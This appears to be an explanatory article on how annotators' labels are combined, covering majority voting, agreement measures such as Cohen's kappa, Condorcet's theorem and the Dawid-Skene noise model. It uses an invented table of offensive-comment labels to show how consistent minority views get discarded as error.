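# What majority voting and annotator noise models discard when they combine people's labels

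## How several people's answers become one label

Data annotation is attaching labels to raw material, such as text, images or video, so that engineers can train or test a computer system on it. A filter for abusive comments, for example, learns from thousands of comments that people have already sorted into abusive and harmless. These people are called annotators, or raters in some studies, and each thing they label is an item. Because one person may make a mistake, dataset makers often ask several annotators to label the same item and then reduce their answers to one. This step is called aggregation, and the aggregated label is often called the gold label or ground truth.

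The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote. The main alternative is a noise model, a statistical model that estimates how often each annotator errs and gives less weight to those who err more. The best known dates from 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to fit one with the EM algorithm. Both methods suit disagreement that comes from mistakes. But annotators also disagree because they hold different views, and both methods then discard some of those views as if they were mistakes.

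### Who annotates, and why more than one person

Annotators may be volunteers, crowdworkers who do small paid tasks on an online platform, contractors experienced in annotation but without special knowledge of the subject, or experts in the field. The mix has shifted quickly, at least in research. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers on natural language processing. Crowdworkers supplied labels in 46.7% of tasks from 2018 to 2021 and 25.0% from 2022 to 2025, while the share using highly expert annotators rose from 19.2% to 37.2%.

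Commercial labellers, by contrast, are mostly between 18 and 30 and mostly in low-wage countries, according to the sociologist Antonio Casilli, whose findings AFP (2025) reported. Companies now also hire specialists to judge chatbots' answers in subjects such as chemistry. But one dataset maker interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) struggled to find medical experts to label radiology images, even at $75 to $100 an hour.

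Having a second and third person label an item gives some protection against mistakes and shows which items people find hard. But each extra label costs money that could have been spent on labeling new items, so the number of annotators per item stays small. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) reports that it is mostly around three in crowdsourced hate-speech datasets. The three datasets in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) had roughly four, five and eleven labels per item, after the researchers dropped the items with the fewest labels.

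### The table of annotators and items

Before aggregation, the data form a table with a row for each item and a column for each annotator. In a small invented example, five annotators, A to E, have each marked ten comments from a news site as offensive (O) or not offensive (N).

| Comment | What it contains | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threat of violence against another reader | O | O | O | O | O |
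| 2 | Correction of a spelling mistake | N | N | N | N | N |
| 3 | Joke about a nationality's accent | N | N | N | N | O |
| 4 | Racial slur aimed at another reader | O | O | O | O | O |
| 5 | Joke that people from one country are stingy | N | N | N | N | O |
| 6 | Complaint about late trains | N | N | N | N | N |
| 7 | Joke that people from one country are lazy | N | N | N | N | O |
| 8 | Mockery of a reader's dead relative | O | O | O | O | O |
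| 9 | Joke about a nationality's driving | N | N | N | N | O |
| 10 | Thanks for a link | N | N | N | N | N |

Annotator E agrees with the other four on six comments and disagrees with them on comments 3, 5, 7 and 9. Each of those four comments is a joke that relies on a national stereotype, and E is the only annotator who marks it as offensive.

Real tables are far larger and mostly blank. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) analysed a sentiment dataset in which 1,481 annotators gave 59,240 labels to 14,071 texts. The average annotator labelled 40 texts, so only about three cells in every thousand were filled. A hate-speech dataset in the same study had only 18 annotators for 27,665 items, but about five in six cells were still empty.

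Missing labels can be mistaken for disagreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and these gaps accounted for a good part of what looked like a radically different reading of the texts. Outsiders can rarely check for such gaps, since dataset makers publish anything from the whole table to a single column of aggregated labels.

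### The assumption of one true label

A biopsy can settle whether a scan shows a tumour, and the result does not depend on which radiologist looked at the image. If four radiologists miss the tumour and a fifth sees it, the four are wrong. No comparable test can settle whether a joke is offensive. The evidence consists of people's reactions, so the answer may depend on who is asked.

Many tasks fall somewhere between the scan and the joke, and it is easy to misjudge where. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) lists judging the skin tone of a person in a photograph among the tasks where the annotator's own values and assumptions affect the label, though skin tone sounds like a matter of fact.

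Dataset makers can also increase agreement by writing detailed rules. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and their average agreement was 73.9%. The second group followed detailed guidelines on what counts as hate speech and reached 93.7%. The third group had only a short definition and reached 72.5%, about the same as the first group.

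Annotators were assigned to groups at random, so lazier annotators or less clear posts are very unlikely to explain the 20-point gap. Long guidelines may have made people read more carefully, which would explain some of it. But most of it probably arose because people use their own standard when they aren't given a detailed enough one.

Aggregation usually ignores these differences between tasks. It assumes that every item has exactly one correct label, that each annotator's answer is an attempt to give that label, and that any other answer is an error. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that this comes with a further assumption, that the majority's label (or an expert's, where an expert decides) is the most likely to be correct.

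A scan has one correct label, but the majority may not choose it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) notes that on difficult tasks, the people who really know can be outnumbered. When people are asked how they personally feel about a joke, there may be no single correct label. A detailed rulebook can create one by defining the correct label as whatever the rules imply, although no rulebook covers every case.

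Standard training methods expect one answer per item, so people use a single label even when they doubt that an item has only one correct answer. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and three thought some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but still needed a single gold label for the next stage of the work.

### Why annotators disagree

Carelessness is the most familiar cause of disagreement. A tired annotator misclicks, another misreads the instructions, and a third rushes to earn more per hour. In each case, a careful second look would change the label. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time, so a fair amount of the disagreement between two people might also appear if one person labeled the same items again a week later. However, some of this inconsistency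 has causes other than carelessness.

Some disagreement comes from ambiguity in the item. "Nice one, genius" may be an insult or banter between friends, and without the rest of the conversation an annotator has to guess. Harvey and colleagues call this impossibility, because the data do not contain enough information to determine the label, and reserve the word "ambiguity" for instructions that are too vague. The first problem calls for more context and the second for clearer instructions, but in both cases two careful people can choose different labels without either making a mistake.

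Annotators can understand an item clearly and consistently but still label it differently because they apply different standards. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* ranks the annotators of a large emotion dataset from restrictive to expansive, according to how readily they attach several emotions to one text. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), stable tendencies of this kind, together with pairs of annotators who consistently agreed or disagreed with each other, accounted for more of the disagreement than ambiguous items alone could.

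Each cause tends to produce a different pattern in the table. Careless labels are scattered across it. An ambiguous item divides the annotators within its row, whoever they are. An annotator with a different standard departs from the others in the same direction on item after item, so the disagreement runs down one column. Disagreement that recurs in a pattern like this is called systematic disagreement. Annotator E's column fits this description.

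But carelessness can be systematic too. Harvey and colleagues heard in their interviews about annotators who went by keywords instead of reading the text. Someone who skimmed the ten comments and clicked "offensive" at every mention of a nationality could produce E's column exactly. We therefore can't always tell from the labels alone whether an annotator was careless.

The share of disagreement that is due to error varies widely with the task. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) examined conflicting labels for names of people, places and organisations, and attributed 10.5% of the conflicts to annotator error in an English sample, 41.5% in a Danish one and 67.2% in a Bavarian one. Most of the English conflicts came from changes to the written guidelines between versions of the labels. The study sorted every conflict into error, ambiguous text or changed guidelines, so it had no category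 for differences in the standards annotators applied. Its assessors also found it hard to tell error from ambiguity when context was missing.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

Some researchers would drop the word "disagreement". *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. That objection is fair when people label a joke, since their differing views can all hold, but weak when they label a tumour. "Disagreement" remains the more common word, and it need not imply that anybody is wrong.

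### Two meanings of "minority"

A minority judgment is a label that received fewer votes on an item than the winning label. E gave minority judgments on four of the ten comments: 3, 5, 7 and 9. The term describes one label on one item, not the person who gave it.

A minority group here means people who are few in the annotator pool, whatever their share of society. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce the description of a dataset by Haber and colleagues (2023), in which 14 annotators labelled 15,000 online comments, with three annotators per comment. Ten of the annotators were women and four were men, so men were a minority group in that pool. Minority groups often make up an even smaller share of the pool. Among the 1,481 annotators of the sentiment dataset, Prabhakaran and colleagues counted two who identified as Middle Eastern and four who identified as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander,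 and both groups were too small to analyse.

Members of a small group are in the minority in both senses when they share a standard that the rest of the pool does not. Majority voting then overrules their labels repeatedly, always in the same direction. A lone specialist among novices will also give minority answers, which may be correct.

Group membership also doesn't determine how a person will label. Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring individual judgments from group averages. They cite work on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, in which demographic traits did not consistently explain the differences. Annotator E may come from one of the countries in the jokes, or may just dislike that kind of humour, and the table has no information on either.

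### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The obvious way to compare two annotators is to count how often they match. A and E match on six comments out of ten, or 60%. But two people who never read a comment would match some of the time by luck, and they would match very often if both nearly always ticked the same box. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

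κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement comes from how often each annotator uses each label. A marked 3 of the 10 comments as offensive and E marked 7. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "offensive" with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and both "not offensive" with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Chance agreement is therefore 0.42, and

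κ = (0.60 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31.

A and B have a kappa of 1, which means perfect agreement. Zero means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. On a popular scale, 0.21 to 0.40 counts as "fair", but *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes the cut-offs on such scales as arbitrary and without theoretical foundation.

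The correction can make agreement look much lower. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the group that labelled by personal opinion had 73.9% agreement, but its Fleiss's kappa, a related measure for more than two annotators, was only 0.20. The group with detailed guidelines had a kappa of 0.78.

Kappa measures how much two sets of labels match, but not why they differ. The keyword-clicker would have the same kappa of 0.31 with A as an E who had thought hard about every joke. Harvey and colleagues stress that annotators can agree with one another while all misunderstanding the concept in the same way. The perfect agreement among A, B, C and D is therefore evidence that they apply the same standard, but not that the standard is right.

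## Taking a majority vote: what it keeps and what it drops

A majority vote counts the labels on each item and keeps the most common one. For the ten comments in the table, the result is "offensive" for comments 1, 4 and 8 and "not offensive" for the other seven. These labels are identical to A's, so a dataset maker who had hired only A would have had the same data for a fifth of the cost. E's labels did not change any of the results.

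### The rule and its variants

With two possible labels, the winning label has more than half of the votes unless there is a tie. With three or more, a label can win with less than half, so "plurality vote" is a more exact name.

An odd number of annotators prevents ties between two labels. With an even number, a coin toss can settle ties, as in the mathematical model of voting in *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022). Another option is to count a comment as offensive if at least half of its annotators say it is, which resolves every tie as "offensive".

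The threshold can also be higher or lower than half. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, gives the example of juries that convict only if at least 10 of the 12 members agree. A filter for a children's website might instead block a comment on a single vote. E would then decide the label of all four jokes, but a misclick by any annotator could also decide a label. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, think the choice should depend on the purpose. A live stream that tolerates no sexism needs a sensitive rule, while a large social network may want to be surer that most of its users would call a post sexist.

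When the labels are numbers, such as ratings from 1 to 5, dataset makers can average them. If "offensive" is 1 and "not offensive" is 0, each of the four jokes scores 0.2, which at least records that one person in five objected. On longer scales, an average can hide a split. Five people who all choose 3 have the same average as two who choose 1, two who choose 5 and one who chooses 3. Soft labels, which give the share of annotators who chose each label, keep that difference. But a single label per item is still more common, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026). The researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said deciding whether to aggregate at all was the hardest part of finalising their labels.

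Finally, one person can choose among the conflicting labels. This person is usually an expert, though *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* notes that project managers can also give the job to annotators who have performed well. An expert can keep a correct answer that only one annotator gave. But on questions of opinion, the final labels follow one person's standard instead of the majority's.

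### The margin, the dissenter and the pattern

A vote of five to none and a vote of three to two produce the same label, but they are very different evidence. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out how different. Suppose that each annotator independently gives the true label with probability p, and that the two labels were equally likely beforehand. If h annotators chose the winning label and k chose the other, the probability that the winner is true is

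p^(h−k) / (p^(h−k) + (1−p)^(h−k))

If five annotators are each correct 70% of the time, the majority label is 98.6% likely to be correct after a five-to-none vote and 92.7% after four to one. After three to two it is only 70%, no better than asking one person. Someone who receives only the aggregated labels can't tell these cases apart and has to treat every label as about 84% likely to be correct.

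The formula depends only on the difference between h and k, so the total number of votes doesn't matter. List points out that a vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because the margin is 14 instead of 12. He also shows that this stops being true if voters recognise one answer more reliably than the other. The result is hard to believe for real annotators anyway, since 493 people rarely make the same mistake independently.

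Majority voting also discards who disagreed. If two students outvote a dermatologist on a photograph of a mole, the combined label looks the same as if two dermatologists had outvoted a student.

A majority vote also treats each item separately, so it loses any pattern in one person's answers. E dissented on comments 3, 5, 7 and 9, but the aggregated labels would be the same if A had dissented on comment 3, B on comment 5, C on comment 7 and D on comment 9. Readers who see only the aggregated labels can't tell whether the disagreement was systematic or a few scattered mistakes.

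Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, show how much these patterns can reveal. They used DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, and fitted a short list of rules for each annotator. The rules use a conversation's content to predict whether that person will call it unsafe. Some annotators had apparently misunderstood the task. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but they marked a conversation as unsafe when the user said something harmful. Others regularly objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

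The dataset's official labels called these replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues treat the misunderstanding as a failure of the annotation process, but they think the objections to evasive replies have some merit, because the safety policy didn't specify whether evasion was good enough. Clearer instructions would fix the misunderstanding, but resolving the objections requires a decision about the policy. Neither problem is visible in a list of winning labels. The fitted rules describe what an annotator reacts to, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't explain why.

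### How often a group of one in five gets its way

Suppose that a fifth of a large annotator pool shares a standard, and that on certain items its members always give the opposite label to everyone else. The dataset maker assigns annotators at random. With three annotators per item, the group's label wins only if at least two of the three belong to the group, which has a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

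or 10.4%. The same calculation for other numbers of annotators gives the following results.

| Annotators per item | Chance that at least one group member labels the item | Chance that the group's label wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 91.4% | 1.2% |

With one annotator per item, a minority group's view becomes the label in proportion to the group's size. Each extra pair of annotators makes it more likely that someone from the group will see the item, but less likely that the majority label will match that person's view. A dataset maker who pays for eleven annotators per item instead of three therefore collects more dissenting labels, but the published labels reflect the minority view less often.

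The last column also applies to ordinary mistakes. If everyone in the pool shares one standard but slips at random on 20% of items, the wrong label wins 10.4% of the time with three annotators, 5.8% with five and 1.2% with eleven. Voting therefore filters out sincere minority judgments as effectively as careless errors. When the same five people label everything, as A to E did, one consistent dissenter never wins, while random slips would still win 5.8% of the time because several people sometimes slip together.

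The rule for ties can change the result considerably. With four annotators per item, the group's label wins 2.7% of the time if it needs more than half of the votes, 10.4% if a coin flip settles ties, and 18.1% if it wins all ties. So a group that takes offence easily wins between six and seven times as often when comments are marked offensive on "half or more" of the votes as when they need "more than half". The effect is reversed for a group that is slow to take offence.

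In real groups, some members will side with the rest of the pool, which lowers the group's chance of winning the vote, and some outsiders will side with the group, which raises it. But if fewer than half of the pool would give a label, adding annotators still makes that label less likely to win.

Condorcet's jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it, concerns voters who are each right more than half of the time and whose errors are independent. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty. List adds in a footnote that if each voter is right less than half of the time, the probability falls towards zero instead. Suppose only one annotator in five recognises a coded slur and the others take it for an ordinary word. The last column of the table shows how often a majority vote then gives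 the correct label.

Cases like this are normal. Voters share evidence, a language and habits of thought, so when one is misled, the others probably are too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that even an enormous group can be wrong. Adding annotators from the same pool won't help with the slur, but adding annotators who know the slang might, if there are enough of them to win the vote.

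A review of the field, *The Consensus Trap* (2026), claims that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white and male perspective. The arithmetic of voting can't establish this, because voting favours whichever standard is most common among the annotators, and that depends on whom the dataset maker recruits.

### When a plain vote is the best rule

If each item does have one true label, voting has a solid mathematical defence. In the early 1980s Nitzan and Paroush proved which rule makes the fewest mistakes when annotators differ in reliability. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate it as follows. Write each annotator's label x as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight w, add up the results and take the sign of the total:

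label = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ), where wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is the probability that annotator i is right. With natural logarithms, an annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The better annotator can therefore outvote five of the weaker ones, but not six. An annotator who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so the rule counts that person's vote for the opposite label.

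The proof assumes that annotators err independently, that the two labels are equally common and that every pᵢ is known. Of the first two assumptions, Berend and Kontorovich consider only independence a real restriction, because it is easy to estimate how common each label is. The reliabilities pᵢ are harder to estimate, and noise models exist largely to do this. But if all annotators are equally reliable and better than chance, the best rule is a plain majority vote, whatever their exact reliability, because all the weights are equal.

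Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, asked how far this extends when one label is rarer than the other. They compared voting with the best possible guess, made by someone who knows both the annotators' true error rate and how common each label is. Suppose that there are two labels, and that every annotator has the same error rate ϱ, which is below one half and the same for both labels. If ν is the share of items whose true label is "offensive", a plain vote among an odd number of annotators matches the best possible guess on every item exactly when

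ϱ < ν < 1 − ϱ

Majority voting always picks the more probable label only if each label is more common than an error. Suppose annotators are wrong 20% of the time and 10% of comments are offensive. Before anyone votes, the odds that a comment is offensive are 1 to 9. A two-to-one vote for "offensive" multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which makes them 4 to 9. The comment is still only 31% likely to be offensive, so the best guess is "not offensive" despite the majority vote. If 25% of comments were offensive, the same vote would bring the probability to 57%, and the best guess would match the majority. The condition doesn't depend on the number of annotators, because the closest possible vote has a margin of one however many there are.

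The size of the loss varies. In a simulation with a 30% error rate and a 20–80 split between the labels, voting was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the best possible guess. On a real dataset with evenly balanced labels and 20 annotators per item, voting reached 94.2% accuracy, and none of the seven more complicated methods that Purificato and colleagues tried did better. When annotators mistake one label for the other more often than the reverse, the range of ν in which voting is optimal shifts, and more annotators make the shift larger. For tasks with more than two labels, the researchers have results only for simple cases.

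These are good reasons to use a plain vote on scans, spelling or product categories, but much weaker reasons to use it on jokes. "Optimal" here means that the rule recovers the one true label as often as possible. The main theorem assumes that everyone makes the same kinds of error at the same rates, which isn't true of E's column.

Voting can also be defended without treating dissent as error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that jury theorems need only some fact that makes an answer correct, as long as the fact doesn't depend on the vote, and that many apparent disputes about such facts come from badly defined questions. For example, "Is this joke offensive?" is badly defined, but it can be replaced with "Would most adults in this country find it offensive?", which a majority vote among randomly chosen adults can sensibly answer. A view that 20% of adults hold should lose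 that vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* similarly recommends treating annotators on subjective tasks as people making a collective choice rather than as imperfect sensors of a fact.

The defence is sound, but it requires annotators who resemble the population in question. The label also covers only what the question asked, and doesn't measure how the joke strikes the people it makes fun of.

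### What a model loses when it learns from votes

Voting wastes information even when annotators share a standard and differ only by random error. Cheng and colleagues measured this waste for a simple kind of model, with n items and m labels for each. Nearly all annotators agree on items far from the boundary between two classes, and they split almost evenly on items close to it. The probability of each label follows the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. To find the boundary, one analyst fits a logistic regression to all n × m labels, and another fits one to the n majority votes.

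With enough items, both estimates point in the right direction, but their variance, a measure of how much they scatter around the truth, shrinks at different rates as m grows:

all labels: variance proportional to 1/(n × m)

majority votes: variance proportional to 1/(n × √m)

Going from one annotator to 16 therefore divides the variance by about 16 if the analyst uses every label, but only by about 4 if the analyst uses majority votes. Votes do worse because items with a clear answer provide little information about exactly where the boundary lies, and voting makes most of the useful items, the ones people disagree on, look clear. If 60% of people would call a comment offensive, a majority of 101 annotators will call it offensive about 98% of the time. Only items very close to an even split still look uncertain, and their share of the data shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number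 of annotators per item.

Majority voting also makes the model overconfident. A model fitted to all the labels is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. Fitting it to majority votes instead multiplies its coefficients by roughly √m, where m is the number of labels per item, and this pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. If 70% of annotators would call a comment offensive, a majority of 11 will do so 92% of the time, and a model trained on such majorities learns to predict a probability of about 92%. Cheng and colleagues tested this on two real datasets and one partly simulated one. Models trained on all the labels were better calibrated and made fewer classification errors than those trained on majority votes.

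Fitting a model to majority votes works better than fitting it to all labels when annotators' errors don't follow the curve that the model assumes. In that case, adding annotators eventually stops improving the fit to all labels, while the fit to votes keeps improving at its slower rate. Voting also loses little when annotators split almost evenly on most items, and it loses the most on easy tasks.

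In this analysis, all annotators share the same boundary and may differ only in how carefully they apply it. The √m loss therefore comes on top of any loss of minority views.

### What happened to sexism labels

Pandya and colleagues checked whether minority views were lost in two datasets of social media posts. In one, EDOS, three trained annotators sorted each sexist post into one of 11 categories, and an expert settled disagreements. The researchers compared the expert's labels with those from a majority vote and from a deliberately odd rule that picks the label the fewest annotators chose. The table gives the share of posts in the five categories the researchers considered easy to overlook.

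| Category | Majority vote | Expert | Least common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of harm | 0.92% | 1.75% | 2.45% |
| Dehumanisation and sexual objectification | 6.54% | 5.69% | 10.33% |
| Backhanded gendered compliments | 0.71% | 1.35% | 3.41% |
| Condescending explanations or advice | 0.92% | 1.15% | 4.59% |
| Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 1.79% | 2.08% | 5.36% |

Some of this disagreement arose because a post could fit several categories but annotators could choose only one, and it had little to do with differing opinions about sexism. Most annotators chose the category that was easiest to spot. One post called for a named activist to be imprisoned and personally punished, and also insulted her. The majority labeled it as slurs and insults, while the minority labeled it as support for mistreating an individual woman. Both labels are accurate, but the majority vote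 kept only the less serious one.

The last column probably exaggerates the loss. When someone misclicks among 11 categories, they will often land on a rare one, which the least-common-label rule then selects. The expert's labels are a fairer comparison, and the gap for mistreatment is small, with 2.08% for the expert and 1.79% for the majority vote. In the study's test data, the order reverses, with 2.13% for the expert and 2.82% for the majority vote, although the least common label still gives the highest share at 3.93%.

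To find out how many of the minority labels were mistakes, the researchers drew 100 posts with conflicting labels from each dataset. One expert classed each disagreement as either valid, meaning that someone could explain and justify the minority label, or noise. The expert found 76% of the disagreements valid in EDOS and 69% in the other dataset, where five crowdworkers had labelled each post. In EDOS, most of the valid disagreements came from posts that fitted more than one category. In the other dataset, the usual causes were compliments based on gender, which some people find kind and others sexist, and swear words for women that the writer used casually.

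These percentages are rough. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of about nine percentage points either way, and no one asked the annotators why they chose their labels. Even a label chosen by accident can often be justified. The researchers checked the expert's judgments against GPT-3.5, a language model that was already dated in 2024, and the two agreed 87% of the time. But the prompt asked whether the minority label was valid and requested an explanation only if it was, which may have encouraged the model to find one. Even so, the expert dismissed about a quarter of the disagreements in EDOS and nearly a third in the other dataset as noise, so keeping every minority label would have kept many mistakes.

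## Fitting a Dawid-Skene model: how consistent dissent is scored as error

The best weighted vote depends on how often each annotator is right, but dataset makers rarely have an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the annotators' error rates and the true answers together from the labels alone. Their motivating example was patient records, where measurements contain errors and the true answer is often unavailable.

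*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyses the example from the 1979 paper. Five anaesthetists used the same completed forms to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart. The model left almost no doubt about the category of 40 patients, and most of the errors it found were off by one step.

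Whether a patient is fit for surgery is less clear-cut than whether they have a tumour, and Dawid and Skene put the word "true" in quotation marks. So did Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980) in *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, a study of ten anaesthetists and 200 patients that Skene co-wrote. They estimated a "true" category for each patient but also found clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with one another. Dawid and Skene's model does not represent such clusters.

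### What the model assumes

In the model, each item i has one true label, which nobody observes. Each possible label k has a frequency π_k, the share of items whose true label is k. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix, whose entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that annotator j answers l when the true label is k.

The model also assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. If y_ij is the label that annotator j gave item i, the probability of the whole table of labels is

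L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ π_k ∏ⱼ θ_j(k, y_ij)

The inner product gives the probability of one item's labels if its true label were k. The sum covers every possible k because the true label is unknown, and the outer product combines the items. Fitting the model means finding the frequencies and confusion matrices that maximize L.

Once those values are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each true label. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), work through an item on which two annotators choose label 1 and a third chooses label 2. Label 1 is correct for only 20% of items. The first two annotators would give label 1 to an item of type 2 with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, while the third is more accurate. The two explanations compare as follows:

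label 1 is true: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

label 2 is true: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Label 2 therefore has a probability of 89%, although it lost the vote two to one.

The method needs at least three annotators. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, showed that for questions with two answers, two annotators' labels supply only three independent numbers from which to estimate five unknowns. With three annotators, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. Anyone with only two annotators needs outside information. For example, *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the model to combine labels from two language models and set its starting values from 400 human labels.

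### The two alternating steps

We could calculate each annotator's error rates by counting if we knew the true labels, and we could use Bayes' rule to find the probable true labels if we knew the error rates. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

1. Guess the true labels. In *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), a quicker variant of the method, the first guess is the majority vote, and Walter and Irwig also started from majority opinion.
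2. In the M-step, treat the guess as correct and count how often each annotator gave each label for each true label. The counts give the confusion matrices and the label frequencies.
3. In the E-step, use those matrices to recalculate the probability of each true label for each item, in proportion to π_k ∏ⱼ θ_j(k, y_ij).
4. Repeat the M-step and the E-step until the numbers stop changing.

After the first round, the guesses are probabilities, so an item that is 80% likely to be offensive counts as 0.8 of an offensive item and 0.2 of a harmless one.

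Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", but it can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall. The solution is also ambiguous. If we swap the true label of every item and change each annotator's accuracy from p to 1 − p, the probability of the observed table stays the same, so we can't use the labels to rule out that nearly everyone is usually wrong. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, choose between the two solutions by assuming that the annotators' average accuracy is above one half. This assumption is reasonable for most tasks, but it can't be tested by fitting the model.

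### What happens to annotator E

The calculation is easiest to follow in a simpler version, which *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) calls the one-coin model. Each annotator has a single accuracy p, whatever the true label is. An annotator's vote then has weight ln(p / (1 − p)), as in the optimal weighted vote, except that p is estimated. Gao and Zhou's version treats the two labels as equally common.

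Measured against the majority vote on the ten comments, A, B, C and D are right ten times out of ten and E is right six times. An accuracy of 100% would give a vote infinite weight, and Gao and Zhou warn that an estimate of exactly 0 or 1 can never change again. They therefore keep every estimate a small distance from both ends. With a ceiling of 95%, the weights are

A, B, C and D: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 each

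E: ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

On comment 3, the joke about an accent, the four votes for "not offensive" now have a combined weight of 11.78, and E's vote for "offensive" has a weight of 0.41. The odds against "offensive" are about 87,000 to 1. None of the ten labels changes, so the algorithm has already converged. It reports E's accuracy as 60%, which a reader could easily mistake for a measurement of how carefully E works.

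The extreme odds come from the assumption of independent errors. If E were instead right about all four jokes, A, B, C and D would each have an accuracy of 60% and would have made the same four mistakes by coincidence. Under the model, that explanation makes the table more than 100 million times less probable. A more natural explanation is that four people share one standard and the fifth has another, but a model with one true label per item can't represent that.

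E's estimated accuracy also depends on the mix of items in the dataset. If E disagrees with the majority on every joke about a nationality and on nothing else, the estimate falls as the share of such jokes rises.

| Nationality jokes per 100 comments | E's estimated accuracy | Weight of E's vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 2.94 |
| 20 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 40 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 50 | 50% | 0 |
| 70 | 30% | −0.85 |

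E has the same opinions in every row. The model rates E as one of the best annotators in the first row, but in the last row it treats E's vote as evidence for the opposite label, even on comments that have nothing to do with nationality. If two people with E's record in the last row were the only ones to label a death threat, and both marked it as offensive, the model would give it a 16% probability of being offensive.

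Inverting votes makes sense for an annotator who has mixed up the two buttons, because the mix-up affects every item, whereas E disagrees only about one kind of joke.

When five annotators label everything, as A to E did, the model and the majority vote give the same labels. They can differ in a larger dataset, where each item has its own mix of annotators. Suppose that two people with A's record and three with E's record label a new joke. A vote marks it as offensive, three to two. The model adds up the weights instead:

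not offensive: 2 × 2.94 = 5.89

offensive: 3 × 0.41 = 1.22

The model reverses the vote and gives "not offensive" a probability of 99%. At these weights, fifteen people with E's record would have to object to outweigh two people with A's. Because the model gives members of a small group low weights, it can overturn even the few majority votes that the group would win by chance.

### Dissent in one direction only

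The full model uses a confusion matrix instead of a single accuracy, so it can separate two kinds of error. Against the majority's labels, E's ten answers look like this:

| Label the model takes as true | E says "offensive" | E says "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (3 comments) | 3 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Not offensive (7 comments) | 4 (57%) | 3 (43%) |

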